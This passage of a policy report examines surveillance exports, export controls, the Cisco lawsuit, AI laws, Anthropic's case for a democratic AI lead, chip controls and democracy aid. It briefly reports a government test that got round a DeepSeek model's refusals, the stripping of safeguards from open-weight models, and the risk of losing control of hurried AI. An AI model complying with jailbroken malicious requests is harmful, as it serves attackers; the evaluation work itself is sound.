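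Enforcement is weak partly because governments want the sales. In 2007 the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, offered a $35 webinar on selling to China's security market. Between 2006 and 2013, members of Congress introduced five bills to extend the Tiananmen restrictions to newer policing technology, but all failed. A 2024 proposal to restrict exports of facial recognition systems stalled after companies objected.

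Companies can also get around existing rules. Chinese firms that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them through American cloud services abroad, and four attempts in Congress to stop this had failed by October 2025. Hikvision and Dahua use Amazon's cloud to offer video surveillance to customers outside China, according to their own marketing. Recorded Future (2022), a security company, found that police bodies in Xinjiang appeared to have bought at least 481 hard drives from Seagate and Western Digital in the first half of 2022, more than two years after the blacklisting. Such purchases aren't necessarily illegal, since US rules may not cover drives made abroad.

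Export controls tend to come after the technology is installed. Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015 and the mass detentions began in late 2016, but the United States did not blacklist the police until October 2019. Governments usually wait for proof of abuse, by which time the system is already working. The EU's clause can apply earlier, because it requires only a risk of repression.

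A control imposed after the technology has been sold can still have some value if it covers repairs, updates and replacement parts. The police databases that track Yang Guoliang, a farmer in Jiangsu who has fought the seizure of his land for 16 years, still run on Oracle and VMware software, with maintenance contracts signed as recently as 2025. Cutting off support could make such systems less reliable, though probably only modestly, because Chinese contractors can do much of the maintenance. A cutoff would also give police another reason to switch to Chinese products.

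### Suing the suppliers

Victims have also sought damages from companies. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued Cisco in California. They alleged that Cisco had built custom parts of the Golden Shield and that police had used the system to identify and torture them. Cisco denies this. The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in US courts, and on a 1991 law against torture.

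The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case in June 2026 with *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, without deciding whether the accusations were true. The majority held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 law, because only Congress can weigh the effects on foreign policy. It also held that the torture law covers people who subject somebody to torture, but not those who help them.

*The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) argues that American companies can now help repressive governments with little fear of federal lawsuits. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. Victims can still try state courts and courts abroad. The ruling changes less than Scheffer's argument suggests, since only 52 of about 300 suits under the 1789 law had succeeded by 2022, and none of them had made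 surveillance exports unprofitable. But it removes one of the few ways to penalise a supplier without relying on a government to act. Congress could partly restore it by adding a few words about aiding and abetting to the torture law.

### Human-rights law

Human-rights treaties and AI laws restrict what governments may do with surveillance technology, whoever sold it to them. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Countries that join the treaty must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people harmed by it have a remedy. For private companies, each country can either apply the treaty directly or take other suitable measures. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day.

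The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. Governments do not have to apply its rules to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law, and the treaty excludes national defence altogether. Autocrats officially justify most of the surveillance that keeps them in power on national security grounds. The treaty also has no court of its own, so members mainly report to each other.

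China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022. Georgia signed on the first day, but its police have since used facial recognition to fine people who took part in protests in Tbilisi. The European Court of Human Rights has more power, since its judgments bind the states under its authority. But when it ruled for the Moscow protester Nikolay Glukhin in 2023, Russia had already left the court's system and stopped complying with its judgments.

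The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since February 2025 it has banned several practices that autocracies use, including:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases;
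- using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or political opinions.

Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority has to approve each use, though in an emergency police can start before they have approval. The rules for facial recognition on recorded footage are looser, even though Russian police have used recordings to find protesters.

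The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, defence or the military, so a government could try to move a banned system from its police to its intelligence service. National authorities do most of the enforcement, which leaves it largely to the governments the Act is supposed to restrain. The ban on live facial recognition was already in force when Hungary allowed facial recognition at banned Pride marches in 2025, but lawyers disagreed over whether the Hungarian system, which compared still images, counted as live.

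The Act also has limited reach abroad. It applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems' results are used there. It does not stop a European company from selling a foreign police force a system that would be illegal in the EU. Such a sale needs permission only if the export regulation covers the product.

### Conduct at home

Democracies that ask others to give up surveillance tools often buy the same kinds themselves. When the AP asked about repression in Xinjiang, the region's government called the United States "a true surveillance state". Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) concludes that democratic and authoritarian governments both use technology in ways that erode human rights, and that some tools are too intrusive for anyone to use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems in more detail.

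| System | Where | A problem the study describes | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, number-plate cameras | United States, over 6,000 cities | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits fail | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain, 13 police forces | Operators have wide discretion and there is no specific law | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, welfare fraud detection | Amsterdam | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Dismantled |
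| Lavender, military targeting | Israel, used in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Arbitrary signs of suspicion lead to detention | Expanding |
| Sfera, metro facial recognition | Moscow, Russia | Police detained past protesters before public holidays | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues expected the harmful features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found similar ones in both, such as linked databases and safeguards that nobody enforces. But Bernard points out that arresting people in advance and monopolising information appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed only on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Israel's army says that its analysts check each target against international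 law.

The study cannot show that the democratic systems are as dangerous as the others. It covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough had been written about them in English. It looked for features that enable repression and left those that prevent it, such as free courts, newspapers and elections, for later work. It also found, surprisingly, that more is known about the Xinjiang platform's technology than about Flock's. This is little evidence of Chinese openness, because outsiders learned about the platform from leaks and by reverse-engineering the police app.

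Amsterdam is the best evidence that a democracy can restrain itself. The city published tests showing that its system was biased and performed worse than the existing process, and then dropped it. But it was a welfare system and only one of the six, and none of the four police systems has closed.

The United States has been less consistent about spyware. A 2023 presidential order forbids agencies to use commercial spyware that poses security risks or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. In August 2025 the immigration service revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded spyware company, months after WhatsApp said that about 90 users, including journalists, had been targeted with Paragon's product.

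Hypocrisy probably makes little difference to Beijing, which would reject the criticism anyway. It matters more to importing governments that hear both sides' sales pitches, and to the countries that supply nearly two-thirds of the surveillance AI deals in autocracies and weak democracies, whose cooperation any effective control would need. Democracies can credibly refuse to supply a police force that detains people for their opinions, even if their own police use cameras, because they are objecting to the detentions. They have a much weaker case when they condemn a technology that their own police use without a specific law, independent approval or published error rates. The EU could quickly remove one contradiction by banning its companies from exporting systems built for practices it prohibits at home.

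## Keeping a democratic lead in advanced AI

Controls on cameras and spyware mostly cover tools that police forces already use. A broader proposal, focused on future AI, is for democracies to build the most capable systems well before any autocracy does, then use their lead to defend themselves and to bargain with autocratic governments. Dario Amodei has done the most to develop the idea. His company, Anthropic, sells AI models and competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain if governments hold those developers back.

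### The plan

Amodei published the plan in October 2024 in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes its main passages with approval. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to build AI quickly while blocking autocracies' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries accepted, the coalition's strongest opponents would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer than competing.

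He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. That programme is also a warning, because the United States supplied the Shah of Iran with a research reactor, and the clerics who overthrew him inherited it.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called refusing to sell chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China perhaps the most important single step. He also wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Later that year, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition whose members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend each other and coordinate their safety rules. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and limit their own governments' use of AI. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries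 as they met its standards.

The ban on AI-powered repression matters most to people living under autocracies, because it would reward a government for not building a system of control. But the rulers who would gain most from such a system have the least reason to accept the ban. Corr thinks the benefits might be large enough to persuade rulers to make democratic reforms, and that they might even lift censorship voluntarily. A personalist dictator would need a very good offer, because he has good reason to fear losing power. The offer is more likely to work on governments that have bought some cameras but don't yet depend on them to stay in power. Dictators would also want medicine that slows ageing for themselves, but giving it to them could prolong their rule by delaying their deaths.

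### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two ways the AI competition between the United States and China could go by 2028, when the company expects transformative AI. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so an ability that appears in the United States in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

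In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government adopts AI faster than democracies do. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries, running models that are cheap and good enough, and this gives Beijing influence there.

Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these scenarios and leaves out some important possibilities, such as that the United States might win the race and then use AI against its own citizens, or that Chinese police might get everything they need from models two years behind the best. Several of the policies it recommends, including promoting American AI abroad and punishing companies that copy American models, would also be good for Anthropic's business.

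Its commercial interest is a reason to check the claims, but it does not make them false. Amodei also asks for binding regulation of his own industry and lists AI companies among the possible threats to freedom. Some opponents of chip controls have money at stake too. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, spent $5 million lobbying against his 2025 bill to give American buyers priority.

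### Why chips

Developing advanced AI takes skilled researchers, data, electricity and computing power. China has plenty of the first three, so supporters of a democratic lead focus on computing power. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and track, unlike ideas, and a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control the hardest steps in making them. China has no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

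Computing power also helps developers find better methods, because they must run many experiments to learn which ones work. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to grow into an advantage in algorithms, especially once AI does much of the research. This is the main reply to people who think scarcity will make Chinese developers more inventive. Chinese developers have been inventive, but they could probably have done more with more chips.

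Others worry that the controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on this years before the controls began, and cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also thinks China is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Huawei's output could grow even as that percentage halves, if Nvidia's output grows faster. The percentage matters for a race to build the best model, but China's total number of chips is what matters for repression inside the country.

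### The controls at the end of 2026

American policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that nobody ever enforces |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
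| January 2026 | Officials stop presuming that they will refuse H200 licences and start judging each application |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill |

The January rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers and required an independent laboratory to test the chips first. It left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

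Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and officials approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports 150,000 for Tencent, which also sells censorship tools. The Pentagon lists Tencent among companies with alleged ties to China's military.

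Far fewer chips have reached China than these approvals suggest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing restricts imports to get its companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping. For 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price, so that quarter's sales probably don't include most of the chips in Hong Kong.

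Chinese developers can also use American chips without a licence. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times, cited by Anthropic, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, trained their best models in South-East Asian data centres. This was legal because American law covered chip sales but not remote access.

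The November rule is meant to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to slow the development of China's best models, but it also shows that the rule was not mainly aimed at censorship, since platforms can suppress posts by ranking them low.

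Congress may go further. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the three bills would give lawmakers more control over chip exports, require location trackers on some chips, and restrict China's access to chip-making equipment. Support for the bills grew after the scandal. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. They will become law only if the defence bill passes, as it has every year for half a century.

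The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and at the end of the year it was still a matter of months. Anthropic attributes the small gap partly to smuggled and rented chips and partly to distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If this is right, tighter enforcement could widen the lead considerably. But Chinese companies would still have talented researchers, and nobody outside those companies can say how much of their progress depends on copying.

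### Would a lead stop repression at home?

The answer depends on how much computing power each kind of control needs. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10^15 simple calculations a second. The table gives rough estimates of how many H200s a government would need to watch 1.4 billion people.

| Task | Chips needed | Share of the 879,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a photograph of every person with every identity photograph in the country, once a day | about 230 | 0.03% |
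| Have a language model read 5,000 words of each person's messages a day | about 16,000 | 2% |
| Assign a human-level AI watcher to one person in 1,000, around the clock | about 1.4 million | 160% |
| Assign one to everybody | about 1.4 billion | 160,000% |

The first row assumes that each comparison takes about 1,000 calculations and that the chips run at a tenth of their top speed. The second assumes that a chip can process 5,000 words a second, so each person takes one second of chip time. The last two assume that one chip can run one watcher, a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The total for face matching leaves out finding faces in video, which much cheaper chips, often inside the cameras, can do.

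Even if these estimates are ten times too low, China has more than enough chips to match faces and could probably read a large share of its people's messages. No realistic export control would stop this. Export controls could only delay the forms of repression that need the most computation, in which AI systems follow individuals continuously and direct the response, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

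The supply of data-centre chips also doesn't limit the people and machines that carry out arrests. An autocracy that wanted to replace its police would need loyal software and many robots or armed drones, which can run on smaller chips. A democratic lead could slow the autocracy's research on these tools, but the delay might be no longer than the lead itself. If a government has a 3% chance of falling each year, it has a 3% to 6% chance of falling during a delay of one to two years.

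Amodei suggests that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but he says little about how. The coalition could not safely use force against a nuclear-armed state. It could offer a bargain, but China's leaders have little reason to accept one. It could also try to weaken an autocratic government from within, but that might provoke the repression the coalition meant to prevent.

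A lead would do much more for people outside an autocracy than for those inside it. It could stop an autocratic government from using advanced AI to conquer or intimidate its neighbours. Independent countries are the main safeguard in Caplan's estimates, and they also provide the trade, example and refuge that have helped to end autocracies before. On this argument, a lead is worth having even if it never frees anybody in Xinjiang.

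### Open-weight models

A lead in the best models also does little to keep the police from getting slightly weaker ones. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. A police force can run the model on its own computers, remove its safeguards, and keep using it after a falling-out with the supplier. The developer could not cut off access, as the maker of the Pegasus spyware can.

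The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. Anthropic points out that businesses use them less than closed American models and that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best work private. If that continues, the models that anyone can download will fall further behind the best ones. But a model a year behind may be good enough for reading messages or summarising case files.

Open weights also help people whom governments would like to silence. A journalist can use a downloaded model without sending questions to a company that might pass them to the government, and a small country can avoid renting its AI from a foreign power. The censorship that Ryan and colleagues found inside Chinese models makes them a poor choice for either. Democracies could support good open-weight models of their own, although autocratic police could download these too. Restricting open weights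 in democracies would accomplish little while Chinese companies keep releasing them.

### Racing and safety

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the whole strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. One reason to worry is that a country that won by hurrying might lose control of the AI it had built.

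Anthropic agrees that a close race is dangerous, because companies would release models with less testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It concludes that democracies need a lead large enough to let them slow down. It also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's testing centre used a common trick to get round the models' refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

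This argument supports denying chips to China, which widens the lead without anyone having to work faster, but it gives little support for building AI as quickly as possible. American companies also race each other, and a two-year lead over China would not give OpenAI, Google or Anthropic a lead over the others. The extra time would make AI safer only if the law required companies to spend it on testing. Amodei asks for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous models, so a government that adopted his chip policy without his safety rules would be following only part of his plan.

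### Hostility and backsliding

Hostile policies from abroad can help rulers justify control at home. The Chinese government can quote Amodei on degrading autocracies from the inside, or Corr on democratising China, when it accuses critics of working for foreigners. But China had the first stage of its Golden Shield working by the end of 2006 and was carrying out mass detentions in Xinjiang by 2017, years before the chip controls, so the controls can't be the reason for its police state. Talk of changing China's government is much more useful to Beijing's propaganda than a refusal to sell chips, and the coalition would lose little by dropping it.

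The democracy in the lead might also become less democratic. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing countries too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and of giving dangerous technology to a military under a reckless president. Amodei partly shares this fear. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, behind China's Communist Party and ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres.

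He proposes several protections. The law would ban fully autonomous weapons in policing, and courts or a legal panel might control an off switch for military ones. Agencies could no longer buy bulk personal data for surveillance. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. These laws would be useful in any democracy. But a government that had already begun to weaken its courts could ignore them, so they need to be in place before the lead in AI gives it new power.

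Spreading the lead across several countries would be a further safeguard. If essential chips and equipment come from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, an American president who turned AI against the public would still depend on foreign suppliers who could object. An alliance in which one country owns every leading model would offer much less protection.

### What middle powers can ask for

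In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every leading AI company is in the United States, which would leave American allies dependent on decisions made in Washington. The November rule, for example, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling, but exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian company in São Paulo may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can buy without one. Brazil is a democracy, and under Amodei's plan it should be one of the first countries to receive chips freely.

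Middle powers have some influence. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so stricter controls would be costly for the Netherlands. In return, it could ask for a written guarantee of chips and access to the best models, with notice before any change. Corr suggests a joint AI task force of the G7 and NATO that closely involves Taiwan and South Korea, which would at least give suppliers a say. Sucha proposes €5 billion a year of European public investment, which would reduce dependence more directly, though American companies spend far more.

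After the reversals of 2025 and 2026, allies have good reason to want such guarantees in a treaty. They also have reason to keep open-weight models on their own computers as a backup, even if they normally use better American ones.

### Agreements with China

Washington and Beijing have begun to reach limited agreements. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to Bessent, they agreed in November that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

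Anthropic thinks China is most likely to cooperate on safety when the United States has a large lead. The November meeting took place on the day the new chip rule came into force, which is some evidence that pressure and talks can go together. But the controls could still provoke more retaliation. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

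Neither agreement restricts what a government does to its own people. Amodei doubts that most international cooperation on AI will work, but he wants a taboo against AI-enabled totalitarian rule and would treat some mass surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. China's government would not sign such an agreement. A narrower request might have a better chance, such as extending the military promise to police drones, so that a human has to decide whenever a machine uses force against a crowd. Inspectors could not easily check compliance, and a frightened ruler might break the promise. Even so, it would protect the chance that somebody refuses to fire, which democracies cannot do from outside by leading in AI.

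## Supporting democracies at risk

Outsiders can do more in a country whose government can still lose an election than in a closed autocracy, because the country still has independent courts, newspapers and opposition parties that can accept help openly. Democracy support is the money, training, technology or diplomatic backing that outsiders give to such institutions and to democratic movements. Typical grants pay for training judges, keeping voter rolls accurate, investigative reporting, and lawyers for people the police detain.

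An independent check on an election count is one of the cheaper things donors pay for. Observers visit a random sample of polling stations, record the results, and send them to a central team that estimates the national result. If officials change the totals after the polling stations report, the estimate won't match the official result. A church-led group did this in Zambia in 2021 with foreign funding. Its estimate agreed with the official result, which made it harder for the losing president to dispute his defeat. The method can't detect cheating before the count, such as jailing a candidate.

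### What American aid achieved

The best-known test of whether this money works is *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2007). Earlier studies had mostly lumped democracy programmes together with aid for roads, health and schools. Finkel and colleagues used the budget records of USAID, then the main American aid agency, to separate out the democracy money. They compared it with each country's score on a 13-point scale from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties.

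Donors tend to favour countries where democracy is already advancing, so simply comparing countries that got a lot of aid with those that got little would make aid look better than it is. Finkel and colleagues gave each country its own starting level and its own trend, then tested whether its score rose above that path in years with more aid. In simplified form:

score = starting level + trend × years + 0.026 × democracy aid in millions of dollars + other factors

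The other factors include economic growth, political violence and how democratic nearby countries were. An extra $10 million in a year was associated with a score 0.26 points higher, or roughly six years of progress at the 0.04 points a year the average country was gaining anyway. But the average country received $2.3 million a year, which would add 0.06 points. Raising a score by one point would take about $38 million, if the relationship held at sums that large.

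Other kinds of American aid had no detectable effect. The result for democracy aid held when the researchers controlled for all lasting differences between countries, and when they allowed for the possibility that democracy was attracting the aid. To test the second, they predicted aid from a country's priority in American foreign policy, measured by mentions of senior US diplomats in the *New York Times*. The test is imperfect, because diplomats may also put direct pressure on the governments of high-priority countries.

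The project's one negative result was that countries that received more human rights aid had more reported violations, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt research finds US assistance for democracy building works* (2005). A likely reason is that rights groups with more money document more abuses.

### What later studies found

Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues added later years in *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014* and found that the effect of aid fell dramatically after 2001. Aid still helped countries in the middle of the range between autocracy and democracy, especially where the United States gave little military or police aid. It was less effective in backsliding countries, which need it most.

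*Does aid support democracy?* (Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin, 2021) reviews 90 statistical studies. Of the 32 that looked at democracy aid, 26 found a positive effect, nine a negative one and five none, with some studies counted more than once. General development aid did worse, with 39 positive and 30 negative findings among 64 studies. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and researchers may be more likely to publish positive results. The review is good evidence that democracy aid seldom does harm, but it gives little indication of how much the aid helps.

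Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist (2022), in *Aid's impact on democracy*, studied 148 low- and middle-income countries from 1995 to 2018. They estimated that 10% more core democracy aid (aid for civic groups, elections, media and human rights) raised a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index by 0.14 points out of 100. By the same formula, doubling the aid would add about one point. A country has to lose more than ten points to join V-Dem's list of countries that are becoming more autocratic, so doubling aid would offset only a small part of such a fall.

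Even that estimate may be too high. It halved, and could have been due to chance, once the researchers accounted for military spending and the politics of neighbouring countries, though a second version of their model gave firmer results. In one comparison, core aid was about four times as strongly linked to improving democracy as to preventing its decline.

Some narrower studies are more encouraging about stopping a decline. IDOS (2021), a German research institute, counted 93 presidential term limits in Africa and Latin America between 1990 and 2014. Presidents tried to evade about half of them and succeeded 34 times, nearly three out of four attempts. Nowack and Leininger (2021), in *Protecting democracy from abroad*, found that democracy aid helped to defeat these attempts but was less effective at deterring them. This may be because the aid mostly strengthens the courts and campaigners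 who resist, and a president learns how strong they are only when he tries to evade the limit.

Aid may also work better alongside sanctions. *Countering autocratization from the outside* (Corda and Cassani, 2026) studied African countries that became more autocratic between 2000 and 2023. Neither sanctions nor extra democracy aid had a clear effect alone, but sanctions combined with a large increase in aid were associated with a recovery or a slower decline. The combination takes money from leaders and supports their opponents, while either measure alone does only one of these. However, donors may be most willing to do both where the opposition already looks strong, which would make the combination seem more effective than it is.

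Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *Democracy Aid*, conclude from recent research that money sent through civic groups and independent media does more for democracy than money sent through governments, which can divert it. They also cite a finding that governments become more repressive after donors suddenly cut aid to civic groups. A small grant that lasts ten years may therefore be safer than a large one that a new minister could cancel.

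### Diplomatic pressure

Diplomats can act faster than aid programmes. After Bernardo Arévalo won Guatemala's presidential election in 2023, prosecutors tried to overturn the result. In December the United States restricted visas for nearly 300 Guatemalans, including more than 100 members of congress, and Latin American and European governments backed Arévalo. He took office in January 2024. Indigenous groups had also blocked roads for weeks in his support, so foreign pressure was not the only reason he succeeded. Foreign governments probably helped most by making politicians and business owners fear losing their own access to the United States.

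The same tools can be used against democratic institutions. In July 2025 the Trump administration used the Magnitsky programme, which is meant for human rights abusers, to sanction Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge overseeing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup. Brazil's courts convicted Bolsonaro anyway, but a smaller country might have given way. The administration lifted the sanctions that December.

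### EU membership and frozen funds

The EU can offer membership, which is much more valuable than grants. Membership requires stable democratic institutions and brings access to a huge market, the right to work abroad, and large subsidies. Kelemen and Knutsen cite research suggesting that the EU is particularly effective in eastern Europe when it links democracy to membership talks or easier visas.

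In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks with former communist countries because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. Opposition parties took power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined the EU alongside its neighbours in 2004. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence. Thousands of people protested, EU officials warned that the law endangered Ukraine's bid to join, and parliament reversed it nine days later.

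In both countries, leaders or voters badly wanted membership, but Georgia's ruling party cared more about keeping power. The EU made Georgia a candidate in December 2023, but the government passed a foreign-agent law the next spring and then put off membership talks until 2028. No subsidy is likely to persuade a leader who could lose power and go to prison if he met the conditions.

The EU loses much of this influence once a country has joined, as Hungary and Poland showed, and the main thing it can still do is withhold money. In December 2022 EU governments suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption and weak legal safeguards, and the European Commission held back billions more. After Hungary gave its judges more independence from the government, the Commission released about €10 billion in December 2023, a day before a summit at which Viktor Orbán could have blocked membership talks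 with Ukraine. The timing made the decision look like a bargain over Ukraine, and Orbán kept most of his control over the media and public contracts. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 because it missed a deadline.

The EU's freeze on Hungary's funds may have mattered more to voters than to Orbán. The opposition promised to get the money released, and it won in April 2026, though a weak economy and corruption also hurt the government. In Poland, too, the promise of EU money helped the opposition more than it changed the government's behaviour. The Commission withheld Poland's pandemic recovery funds over political control of the courts, and the governing party made only partial changes before it lost the 2023 election. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion, based on the new government's plan to restore the courts. Poland's president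 then blocked much of the plan, when the Commission had already given up its best means of pressing for it.

The EU uses pressure sparingly outside its own region. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026) reports that the EU added only 19 names to its global human rights sanctions list in 2025 and that it has deepened cooperation with autocracies such as those in the Gulf.

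### Why opening an economy can backfire

Donors and lenders often ask for economic reforms, such as privatisation and freer trade, partly in the hope that people who don't depend on the state for a living will demand more freedom. But Kaire estimates that about half of all autocracies became more repressive instead, as leaders cracked down to reassure worried insiders. The risk is greatest where generals and party officials are strong enough to remove the leader, who then has more need to appease them.

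In Cuba the party and the army gained power under Raúl Castro, so Kaire thinks American pressure for market reform could increase repression there. He also expects leaders to crack down harder if they fear an international trial, since losing power would then be worse for them.

His evidence comes from autocracies and doesn't show that trade endangers a working democracy. It matters most for an elected government that already relies on a powerful army or a dominant party. Lenders who want economic reform from such a government should also attach conditions on courts and policing. Before asking for the reform, they should find out who stands to lose from it.

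### The cuts of 2025

The United States was the world's largest donor of democracy aid until January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It then closed USAID and moved what was left into the State Department. Total American foreign aid fell from $68 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to government figures cited in Eco-Business' *How international aid groups are dealing with the pain*.

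Democracy programmes were cut more than most. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) estimates that the administration ended more than 1,600 grants worth over $14 billion, in more than 120 countries. The cuts took 97% of USAID's grants for democracy, human rights and peacebuilding and 51% of the State Department's, including all support for elections. The $14 billion covers grants that would have run for several years, so the yearly loss is much smaller. The government never published a complete list. Nearly half of the affected organisations the coalition surveyed said that American money had made up at least 50% of their budgets, though organisations in serious trouble may have been more likely to answer.

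No other donor has filled the gap.

| Funder | What changed after January 2025 | What remained in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended most of its democracy grants | The National Endowment for Democracy, which gave $286 million in grants in 2024, and some State Department money |
| European Commission | Gave extra money to some groups that had lost American aid | The largest source of European democracy aid, but with a plan to end its separate democracy budget |
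| Sweden | Rescued some groups but cut its democracy aid overall | A reduced programme |
| France, Germany and the Netherlands | Cut democracy aid | Reduced programmes |
| Britain | Cut democracy aid more deeply than other aid | A small programme, with all aid falling to 0.3% of national income |
| Private foundations | The Ford and Open Society foundations kept paying, but few new ones joined them | Far less than the lost American money |

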